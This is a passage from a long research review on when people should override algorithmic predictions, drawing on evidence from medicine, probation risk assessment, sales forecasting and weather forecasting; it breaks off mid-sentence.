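A 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, cited by Kuncel and colleagues, tested more directly for private information. For each study, a bootstrapping model predicts the expert's judgments, a similar model predicts the outcomes, and the analysis measures the correlation between the two models' errors. The correlation would be positive if, for example, candidates whom an expert rated higher than her usual weights implied also tended to do better than the facts implied. It was typically zero or very small, which is evidence against the idea that experts routinely see something the data leave out. It is weaker evidence about rare facts like the broken leg, because an insight that matters in one case out of a hundred may barely change a correlation calculated over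 all of them.

The third objection, which has some merit, is that researchers picked tasks that suit formulas. A comparison requires recorded inputs, a clear outcome and enough past cases to build a formula, and many professional decisions lack at least one of these. The 136 studies cover a much wider range than Meehl's did, but they are still limited to outcomes that someone could count.

### Newer reviews in medicine and criminal justice

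Doctors do better against formulas than the older literature suggests. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 31 studies, with 46 comparisons between doctors and rules that help them decide whether a patient has a condition such as a blood clot, a broken ankle or appendicitis. In 36 comparisons (78%), doctors and rules missed a similar proportion of diagnoses, although the rule gave fewer false alarms in nine of these. The rule missed more diagnoses in eight comparisons and fewer in only two, where it also gave more false alarms.

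Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences come from where each side set its threshold. Two large studies of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, show why. Each compared emergency doctors with a different rule:

| | Patients judged not to have a clot | Share of those who did have one |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (7,940 patients) | 68% | 3.1% |
| Wells score | 69% | 3.2% |
| Doctors (8,138 patients) | 67% | 3.0% |
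| PERC rule | 24% | 1.3% |

The Wells score and the doctors performed almost equally well. The PERC rule looks much safer than the doctors, but it cleared only about a third as many patients, and doctors who cleared fewer patients would also have missed fewer clots. The figures therefore don't show whether the PERC rule or the doctors were better at distinguishing patients with clots from those without.

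In 33 of the 46 comparisons, doctors recorded their findings on a structured form, often with the same items that the rule used, before giving their opinion. Filling in the form may have made their judgments more consistent, which could explain why they did about as well as the rules.

Findings on prognosis are similar. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors' predictions with statistical models. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 direct comparisons of how well each ranked patients, 47% showed no significant difference, 25% favoured the models and 28% favoured the doctors. That last share is far higher than the 6% that favoured humans in the older meta-analysis, but the two are not strictly comparable because the older study counted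 differences by size rather than statistical significance. The evidence is also weak, as 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias.

The models did better on *calibration*, the match between predicted and actual risk. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of dying, about 10% of them die. Only four studies compared calibration, but it matters for overrides because a doctor may rank her patients well by risk and still think all of them are sicker than they are. She would then override the model's estimates upward too often.

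Formulas also outperform people in criminal justice. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of whether someone would reoffend. Risk assessment tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than people did, and the result held after accounting for weaknesses in the studies.

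This result is useful because the older evidence was poor. An earlier review by Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before and that 89% had serious flaws. Many used court or administrative decisions as a stand-in for people's predictions. This is unfair to the people being compared with the algorithm, because a judge may pass a long sentence for reasons other than risk.

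Comparisons with working judges are harder to interpret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the results mixed. Experiments can give a person and an algorithm the same task, but they leave out much of what a judge would see and hear. Studies of real decisions, such as Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison of bail judges with a machine-learning model, have to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

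### AI systems against professionals

Language models have made such comparisons possible on more tasks. A classical formula needs coded facts and past cases with known outcomes, while a chatbot can answer from a written description without training on that particular task.

Mata describes a 2024 psychiatry study in which Kim and colleagues asked three chatbots to name and rank the three most likely diagnoses and explain the reasoning. Although the researchers didn't tune the chatbots or refine the prompts to improve their scores, the chatbots identified obsessive-compulsive disorder more accurately than medical and mental health professionals did. However, diagnosing from a description is only part of a clinician's work. Someone first has to question the patient and decide what to write down, which is when a clinician is most likely to learn something the system doesn't know.

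People still judge research ideas better than AI models do, at least in AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals in the field experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs for which the researchers reported strong confidence in their preferences. They estimate that a human expert would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

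With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. It still scored clearly below the human estimate.

Unlike the others in this section, this test has no outcome to check judgments against. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which were better, so a model that correctly disagreed with the experts would still be marked wrong. Baig and colleagues chose the task because research ideas are hard to verify, and for such tasks expert opinion may be the only standard available. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. By that reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model did little reasoning and had no web search. More time might change both scores.

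### The cases people would choose to override

All these studies score the person's judgment on every case. Someone who can override an algorithm does so only in some cases, and those may be the ones she knows most about.

Grove and Meehl thought arithmetic showed that clinicians' "broken legs", the exceptions they make to a formula, must mostly be mistakes. They reasoned that a clinician who is less accurate than the formula overall must be wrong in most of her disagreements with it.

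Grove and Meehl also noticed a gap in this argument. Many disagreements don't involve a broken leg, and the clinician has simply weighed the same facts differently from the formula, or less consistently. Suppose she and the formula disagree in 200 cases and one of them is right in each (the figures are invented). In 180 of these she has only weighed the facts differently, and she is right in 70. In the other 20 she has noticed something unusual, and she is right in 15. She would lose a head-to-head comparison by 115 to 85. Yet if she saw the formula's answers and overrode only those 20, she would correct 15 mistakes and add five. Grove and Meehl accepted that this could be happening and knew of no study that had checked.

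To do that, she would have to know which 20 cases to pick, and feeling certain is not much help. Mata cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians' confidence correlated only about 0.15 with their accuracy. Melton's study also gives an early hint of what people do when they can see the formula's answer. Counsellors who knew the statistical prediction before making their own tended to be less accurate than the statistical prediction alone, although the difference was only borderline significant. The statistical table did help the weaker counsellors, who predicted as well as the good ones when they had it.

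## Laboratory experiments in which people may overrule an algorithm

Melton's counsellors, some of whom saw a statistical prediction before making their own, took part in an early version of what is now a standard experiment. Researchers take past cases whose outcomes they know, show participants the facts of each case and an algorithm's recommendation, and let them keep or change it. Nothing a participant decides can alter what happened, so the researchers can score harsh overrides as easily as lenient ones, which a court cannot do. (The past cases may themselves be a selected group, such as defendants whom a judge once released.)

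Experiments differ in when and how participants can overrule the algorithm. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), online workers made their own estimate of the risk posed by each of 50 defendants before any advice appeared. In other experiments, the recommendation is already filled in, so a participant who does nothing accepts it. In others, participants choose once, for a whole series of cases, between their own judgment and the algorithm's. That choice shows whether people trust the algorithm more than themselves, but it doesn't let them override individual recommendations.

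### Avoiding algorithms and favouring them

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, used the all-or-nothing choice in five studies with 2,367 people. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Participants and a statistical model had the same eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Those who saw or made predictions also saw how each student had done. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

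The model predicted the students' results much better than the participants did, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.16. But people who had seen the model's predictions, including its mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not. Most of those who saw both sets of predictions saw that the model's were more accurate, and they too were less likely to choose it. The same happened when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, although their average error was about twice the model's.

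Participants seem to have expected too much of the model. Before seeing any predictions, they thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. They lost much less confidence in people after watching them make larger mistakes than the model. In two of the studies, participants also rated people as better than the model at detecting exceptions. This is the broken-leg argument, but nobody here had information that was missing from the model.

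Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. Their participants made a guess, received advice and guessed again, and the researchers measured how far they moved:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Weight on advice measures how far a person moves toward the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it fully. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds. This was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm that had processed their guesses. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when participants thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Predictions of song rankings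 and romantic attraction gave similar results. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result on romantic attraction, and on average they expected the reverse.

These findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Before seeing any results, Dietvorst's participants also either preferred the model or were about evenly divided. People were also less willing to choose an algorithm over themselves than over someone else. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's past performance, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence. Both conditions that made participants less likely to choose the algorithm apply to a probation officer or physician, who compares it with her own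 judgment and sometimes learns of its mistakes.

People can favour an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, and the advice was off by only 1 pound. Someone who first guessed 183 and gave the advice a weight of 0.45 would have revised their guess to 174, which was off by 10 pounds.

Logg and colleagues gave the same tasks to 301 online workers and 70 US national security professionals, who make forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. The accuracy comparison covers only three events, and the result might differ for others, but it is a reason not to assume that professionals will use recommendations better than the public does.

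Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust it. This is an argument for allowing overrides even when they make decisions less accurate. If planners would otherwise ignore the sales software, a company may be better off with some bad overrides than with no algorithm. The argument is weaker for an organisation that can require staff to follow recommendations.

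### What happens when people can change the recommendation

The computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran experiments in which people predicted risk with an algorithm's help. Participants did better with the algorithm's advice than without it, but worse than the algorithm alone, so their changes to the advice made the predictions worse overall.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) looked more closely at which recommendations people change. They asked 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a mathematics test. Participants could see nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or another person, and the researchers had matched the two so that they never differed by more than two percentiles.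 One group had to accept the estimates, while the other could change them. Some people in the second group received estimates from the source they had not chosen.

Letting people change the model's estimates increased the share of choices that favoured the model from 66% to 73%, but made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles for people who had to accept the estimates and 18.0 for people who could change them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so each change added about one percentile to the error on average (0.6 divided by 0.63).

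Participants did not make up for this small loss by catching the worst mistakes. They changed 60% of the estimates that were at least 26 percentiles out, compared with 64% of the rest. When they changed an estimate, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average if it was badly wrong and by 11.3 if it was not.

Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an emergency brake, but the task made success very difficult. For example, the model might put every student with a certain profile at the 50th percentile when one of them was really at the 90th. If nothing in the nine facts distinguished her from the others, participants could not know to override her estimate. Like the bootstrapping experiments, this one tests how people weigh recorded facts, not what a monitor who has met the student could add.

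People can also miss errors they are able to find. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The right figure was in a table, so the task tested care more than judgment. When participants had to supply the right figure for each error they flagged, they made less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, with sceptics catching more errors than people who favoured automation.

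Making overrides laborious may discourage careless ones, but it could also discourage good ones. US federal probation officers, for example, must justify their overrides in writing.

### Explanations

Showing people what an algorithm's recommendations are based on might help them tell which ones are wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl tested this with an AI system that predicted from short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. The system highlighted the words it had relied on, and participants could override its prediction. Some participants saw highlighted words that were relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", and others saw gendered words, such as "he" or "she".

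*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the algorithm when its explanation highlighted gendered words, because they suspected bias. These overrides were no more accurate than those made after seeing job-related words. A system that relies on the word "she" may still be right that a particular woman is a teacher, so a reason to distrust how it works in general isn't necessarily a reason to think it is wrong about her. To improve accuracy, an explanation has to help people tell the system's wrong answers from its right ones, which these explanations did not do.

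### The pooled results

Single experiments differ so much that the averages across them are worth having. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues drew 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of the experiments measured people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. People with an algorithm did considerably better than people without one, but worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and a negative value means that the combination did worse:

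| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| Algorithm better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than the algorithm alone | +0.46 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. The last two rows matter most for overrides. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the algorithm's input. The −0.54 for cases where the algorithm alone did better than people alone therefore mostly measures the harm people did by departing from it. Where people alone did better than the algorithm, the combination beat both, so their overrides must have helped.

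Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the algorithm. This would explain the pattern, but they did not test it directly. Showing people an explanation or the algorithm's confidence made no significant difference.

The overall average uses a demanding standard because it compares the combination of person and algorithm with whichever of the two did better alone, and the analysts identify that one only after seeing the results. A hospital that has never measured its doctors against its software doesn't know which one to use for the comparison.

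Most of those systems predate the spread of chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) review newer experiments with generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The October 2026 version includes 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments reduced this loss to −0.20. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

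The review is weaker evidence about overrides than the number of papers suggests. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and without that comparison an experiment can't show whether people made the AI's answer better or worse. Many of the tasks also involve writing with a chatbot, where there is no single recommendation to accept or reject. Because the review includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the systems in it are probably older than those now in use.

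### Radiologists with more information than the algorithm

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, reports an experiment with professional radiologists that comes closer to the conditions in which overrides ought to help. The experiment varied whether radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they had background information about the patient, which the AI did not use. The background information improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not do so consistently, even though there was plenty of room for improvement.

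Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes when combining the AI's prediction with their own opinion. They gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their opinion although both came partly from the same image, so they counted some clues twice. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to have either the radiologist or the AI decide a case alone than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

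### What the laboratory leaves out

Most participants in these experiments are students or online workers who see a short profile, never meet the person it describes, and can lose at most a small bonus if they are wrong. Many are not offered a bonus. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI, and about 40 of them mentioned only a flat payment. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant risks much more, which may make her more careful but may also make her too ready to jail people.

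People at work may also override algorithms far less often than people in experiments do. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment changed nearly two thirds of the estimates. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a finding that people who use RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending among prisoners in Catalonia, agree with it 96.8% of the time. Officials who disagree in only about 3% of cases might be overriding only when they know an important fact that the tool doesn't take into account, or they might be approving nearly everything without much thought. An experiment in which people override most of the time can't show which is true.

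*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) lists Green and Chen's work among studies that rely on hypothetical cases or observational data, and presents the Dane County court trial as a way to avoid both limitations.

Time is another omission, because most experiments last for one session while an official may use the same algorithm for years. She may come to follow it without thinking, start ignoring it, or gradually learn when it fails. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes of this kind. They propose measuring four effects. Suppose four groups of physicians make the following numbers of correct decisions in the sixth month of a trial (the figures are invented):

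| Experience with the algorithm | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70 |
| Have it for the first time this month | 78 |
| Have had it from the start | 74 |
| Had it from the start but lost it this month | 66 |

The *immediate effect* is the gain for physicians who are new to the algorithm, 78 − 70 = 8. The *habituation effect* compares long-term users with new ones, 74 − 78 = −4. These two effects sum to the *global effect* of long-term use, 74 − 70 = 4. The *skilling effect* compares physicians who have just lost the algorithm with those who never had it, 66 − 70 = −4. A negative value suggests that relying on the algorithm has weakened physicians' own judgment.

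To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some people to have the algorithm throughout and some never to have it, while others start or stop at different times. This requires more participants than a simple comparison of users with non-users, because each estimate uses only some of them. Showing the recommendation in a random selection of each physician's cases is a common alternative, but it can give a biased answer because what she learns from the recommendations she sees may change how she uses later ones.

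None of the four effects measures whether the physicians did better than the algorithm alone. A trial can measure this if the software also records the recommendations it hides and the right decision later becomes clear. Suppose the algorithm alone would have been right in 76 of the 100 cases. The new users' overrides would then have led to two more correct decisions than the algorithm alone, and the long-term users' overrides to two fewer. A one-session experiment would have detected only the gain among new users.

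## Records in which the outcome is seen whichever judgment prevailed

Overrides are easiest to audit when an organisation's records show the outcome whichever judgment prevailed. Police can arrest a person on probation whatever risk level her officer chose, a product sells some number of units whatever the planner forecast, and a hurricane makes landfall wherever the forecaster drew its track. A reviewer can score both the original prediction and the changed one against the same outcome, almost as completely as in a laboratory experiment, without estimating missing outcomes as a review of bail decisions must.

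However, an outcome that everyone can see may still depend on the decision. Forecasts don't change the weather, but a sales forecast can change sales, because a shop can't sell stock it didn't order. A probation officer who raises someone's risk level also supervises that person more closely, which might prevent an arrest the officer had correctly predicted.

### Probation officers who change a risk level

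In their 2020 study of US federal supervision, Cohen and colleagues also counted new arrests in the 24 months after each person's first assessment. For the 27,480 people whose risk level officers overrode, the table gives the share with a new arrest at each original level and at each level the officers chose:

| Risk level | New arrest, by original level | New arrest, by officers' level | People originally at this level | People at this level after override |
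|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12,766 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% | 9,452 | 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% | 5,229 | 4,801 |
| High | 18.2% | 16.9% | 33 | 17,001 |

The arrest rate rises steeply with the original level, leaving aside the 33 people who started at high. It rises much less steeply with the level officers assigned, and is the same for the people they placed at moderate and high, because officers moved people with very different scores into the same level. Of the 17,001 people they placed at high, about 6,000 had started at low, 5,800 at low/moderate and 5,100 at moderate.

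The AUC fell for every type of override:

| Type of override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The AUC of 0.51 for sex offences is weak evidence about officers' judgment. Officers put 93% of this group at the high level, and AUC counts a tie as half a correct ranking. About nine in ten comparisons between someone with a new arrest and someone without were ties, so the AUC was almost bound to be close to 0.5. The discretionary group is a fairer test of officers. The fall there was much smaller, though too large to be chance in a sample of this size.

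Even that test does not measure how well an officer chooses whom to override. Suppose 1,000 people have the same low risk level, and an officer raises 100 of them to the same higher level. Those 100 are twice as likely as the others to reoffend, but an AUC calculated only among them is 0.5 both before and after the override, because they all share a level each time. To see whether she chose well, a reviewer has to compare the people she raised with people at the same original level whom she left alone.

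Cohen and colleagues made this comparison in their 2016 study of 58,524 people, using arrests within 12 months:

| Original level | New arrest, level unchanged | New arrest, raised to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |

People whose own scores put them at the high level had an arrest rate of 32.0%. Those whom officers raised to that level had a combined rate of about 11%, and at each original level they were arrested no more often than people whose level officers had not changed. If officers had private information about the people they raised, it did not help predict arrests, unless closer supervision hid the effect.

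The few lenient overrides look better. In the 2020 figures, officers lowered 175 people to the low level, and 9.7% of them had a new arrest. That rate is much closer to the 7.0% among overridden people who started at low than to the 18.7% among those who started at low/moderate. But 9.7% of 175 is only 17 people, and officers lower levels so rarely that they may do it only in the clearest cases.

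### Other agencies

Similar results come from other places and other risk tools. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, studied 40,539 people in Ontario. Staff had overridden 15.4% of the risk levels, raising 94.1% of those, and the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. This was so even though the analysis included people whose levels staff left alone, which meant that any skill staff had in choosing whom to override counted in their favour.

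*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found 21 studies covering eight risk tools for adults and young people. In the studies that analysed overridden people separately, the average AUC was 0.674 before the override (95% confidence interval 0.638 to 0.711) and 0.593 after it (0.540 to 0.646).

The size of the loss varies. In *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory*, a study of 1,259 young people by Schmidt, Killen and colleagues (2024), prediction fell to chance for the 10.8% whose assessments probation officers had overridden. Cohen and colleagues cite a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio that found a decline too small to be statistically significant. They also cite a Canadian study in which the AUC fell even though most overrides were lenient (144 of 237). This is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions from the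 175 lenient overrides in the federal data.

Canada's federal prison service came close to an accountability review when it examined its own staff's overrides. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Reintegration potential ratings* (2014) covers 11,357 men whom staff had rated on admission for their chances of returning successfully to the community. Staff had overridden 31% of the ratings, and 91% of these overrides lowered the rating. For most of the overridden men, the original rating matched their later behaviour better. The measures of behaviour included time in segregation and suspension of release, which are partly staff decisions. If the changed ratings influenced those decisions, that influence should have made the overrides look more accurate than they were, yet the original ratings still did better. In response, the service considered changes to its computer system, such as making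 staff justify each override.

### Closer supervision

The most serious objection to these studies is that an override may change the outcome. Suppose an officer correctly sees that a low-risk man is about to reoffend, raises his level, and then visits him so often that he doesn't. The AUC counts the override as a mistake, because a man at the high level was not rearrested.

Cohen and colleagues reply that effective supervision can't explain the pattern, because the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. That doesn't follow, since the same 27,480 people appear under both sets of levels and the overall rate has to be the same whether supervision prevented no arrests or thousands.

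The 2016 study by Cohen and colleagues gives a better answer. Officers did supervise people more closely after raising their risk level. Low-risk people moved to the high level averaged 3.1 contacts a month, compared with 1.1 for low-risk people whose level was unchanged. For closer supervision to be hiding good overrides, it would have to cancel out the extra risk almost exactly at each of the three original levels, which would be quite a coincidence, although the study can't rule it out. More contact could also bias the figures the other way, if officers discover more offences by people they see more often.

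Experiments on supervision itself can help. In Philadelphia, Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,559 low-risk people to standard or reduced supervision, which in practice meant 4.5 or 2.4 probation visits a year. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment* reports no evidence that the reduction affected later offending. But the difference of about two visits a year is small compared with the two extra contacts a month in the federal system, and the trial did not test reduced supervision for people at higher risk.

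The wider evidence on supervision is mixed. Brookings' *Study after study shows ex-prisoners would be better off without intense supervision* describes several good studies in which less supervision kept the public just as safe or safer. But *Testing Probation Outcomes in an Evidence-Based Practice Setting* concludes that smaller caseloads "probably reduce criminal recidivism" in agencies that follow evidence-based practices. When Bouchard pooled 27 studies of young people, the direction of the effect depended on whether researchers counted alleged offences or convictions. Doleac and LaForest (2022) call the evidence on the effects of probation and parole extremely limited.

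Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 people on parole in Georgia whose scores were next to a cut-off between supervision levels. Over three years, 55% of those with a harsh override were rearrested, compared with 62% of those whose officer followed the recommendation. After adjusting for various differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that harsh overrides reduced rearrest by 5 to 8 percentage points, while lenient overrides made no clear difference. If they are right, an audit based on AUC would give a poor rating to overrides that were preventing crime.

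Assamidanov and Powell's estimate relies partly on the random assignment of officers to parolees. But the officers did not choose at random whom to override, and the main regression compares people they overrode with people they didn't. Parolees with harsh overrides had more convictions for violence but fewer earlier arrests for drugs (1.26 on average, against 1.89) and property crime, and they were slightly older. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers pick people who are more likely to reoffend, so the true benefit is probably larger than their estimate. The federal data give that assumption little support. Officers in Georgia may have reacted to violent records and so picked people less likely to be rearrested for anything, in which case the gap would exist even if supervision did nothing. Adding criminal history to the regression cut the estimate from 8.0 points to 6.0, and unrecorded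 differences could account for some of the rest.

### Treatment and caution

Officers may also override for reasons unrelated to predicting arrests. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, analysed 15,744 people in Quebec and concluded that overrides stem from a perceived gap between predicting a person's risk and managing it. In the federal data, for example, officers gave electronic location monitoring as a reason for 8.9% of discretionary overrides, probably because monitoring takes much of their time. Among low-risk people, 81% of those with a sex-offence override received treatment paid for by the probation office, compared with 10% of those whose risk level stayed the same.

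Cohen and colleagues doubt that workload is a good reason to change a risk level. They also point out that more than half of the reasons officers gave for discretionary overrides, such as drug problems or earlier offences, were already in the score, so officers were counting them twice. MHS's *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, from the publisher of a widely used risk tool, recommends treating such problems without changing the score. This seems sensible, because the agency can provide drug treatment to a low-risk person without raising her risk level, and the level will still mean the same thing to the next officer who reads the file.

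Caution about severe harm is harder to dismiss. A probation office may reasonably care much more about a rape than about a shoplifting arrest, but most of the results above count both equally. In a 2016 study, Cohen and colleagues found no difference in arrests for violent offences within a year between people whom officers raised to the high level and those they left alone. The rate was 0.6% in both groups among low-risk people and 5.3% in both groups among moderate-risk people.

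The evidence is less clear for sexual reoffending. Orton's 2014 master's thesis on the Ontario data, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory*, found that the adjusted levels predicted sexual reoffending slightly better than the original ones for people convicted of violent or sexual offences, though the difference could easily be chance. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) found that the score predicted sexual reoffending with an AUC of 0.74 among people convicted of sex offences, despite the common belief that general risk tools don't work for them. Only 3.73% of them committed another sexual offence. Wormith and colleagues found that overrides reduced the tool's accuracy most for this group, because they raised risk levels too far.

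Officers may be cautious partly to protect themselves. Thornton's *A risky business* describes probation officers who consciously make defensive decisions because they fear getting it wrong. An officer can expect trouble if someone she rated low-risk commits a serious crime, but probably none if she supervises a harmless person too closely.

An agency that wants to be stricter about sex offences could lower the threshold for close supervision for everyone convicted of one, and still use its risk scores to decide who among them needs the most attention. The federal policy at the time put nearly all of them at the top level while officers assessed them, and the less dangerous ones were meant to move down afterwards. The courts later changed the policy so that officers complete a background investigation before they assign a level.

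Despite their findings, Cohen and colleagues recommend using overrides sparingly rather than banning them, because officers who could not override might supervise low-risk people too closely anyway, or enter false answers to push up a score. Developers of risk tools have suggested limits of 10%, or even 2% to 3%, but Cohen and colleagues know of no study that has calculated the best rate.

### Sales forecasts

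Planners who adjust sales forecasts have a better record than probation officers who adjust risk levels. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy most, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were less successful than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

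An adjustment reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the original error, which helps to explain the result for size. If the software forecasts 400 units and customers buy 430, raising the forecast helps as long as the planner adds fewer than 60. A small change in the right direction therefore nearly always helps a little, so when small changes do harm, planners must often get the direction wrong. A large change can help only when the software is far off, as when a planner knows about a promotion that the software doesn't account for. Such cases are like the broken leg, but in business they are common enough to affect the averages.

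*Effect of Override Size on Forecast Value Add* (Baker, 2018) examines the same questions at a sporting goods manufacturer with 19 business units. It measures the size of an override relative to how much sales normally vary, which is more informative than size alone. Adding 10% to the forecast is a large change for a product that sells almost the same number every month, but a small one for a product whose sales regularly rise or fall by half.

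*Forecast value added* is a way for companies to check whether each stage of their forecasting makes the result better or worse. It works as follows:

1. The company saves the forecast at every stage, starting with a naive one, such as last month's sales.
2. When the real sales figure arrives, an analyst calculates the error of each saved forecast, often as a percentage of sales.
3. The analyst averages these errors over many products and months.
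4. The value added by a stage is the average error of the stage before it minus its own.

Here is an invented example:

| Stage | Average error | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's sales | 30% | |
| Software | 22% | +8 points |
| Planner's adjustment | 20% | +2 points |
| Sales meeting | 25% | −5 points |

The company would get a more accurate forecast by stopping after the planner's adjustment. Comparing only the final forecast with the naive one would miss this, because the final forecast is still the better of the two. If the planner changed only a quarter of the forecasts, her two-point improvement across all products means an average improvement of eight points on the ones she changed.

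The method has some weaknesses. A percentage error gives a product that sells ten units a month as much weight as one that sells ten thousand. Sales records can also make a downward adjustment look more accurate than it was. Suppose a planner cuts the forecast from 500 to 400, the company stocks 400, and customers would have bought 500. The company sells 400, so the planner's forecast looks exactly right. This could partly explain why downward adjustments do well. A company can guard against it by recording orders it couldn't fill.

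Later studies are less encouraging than the averages from 2009. Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the Inefficient Use of Forecasting Systems*, followed a pharmaceutical company for 15 years. Its managers spent a lot of time overriding most of the software's forecasts, and often made them worse. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating Human Behaviour in Response to AI Recommendations for Judgemental Forecasting*, studied planners at a large retailer who could adjust forecasts from an AI system. Large upward adjustments were common and often inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and generally more accurate. Overall, the good and bad adjustments roughly cancelled out.

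People don't necessarily learn from outcomes just because they can see them. The pharmaceutical company's managers had the sales figures every month and kept the same habits for years.

### Weather forecasts

Auditors can get their cleanest data from weather forecasting. Forecasters consult computer model output, called *guidance*, and issue a forecast that may differ from it. Weather services keep both. The actual weather is known within days and doesn't depend on what anyone predicted.

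For temperature, the score is simply the number of degrees by which each forecast missed. For the chance of rain, a common measure is the *Brier score*:

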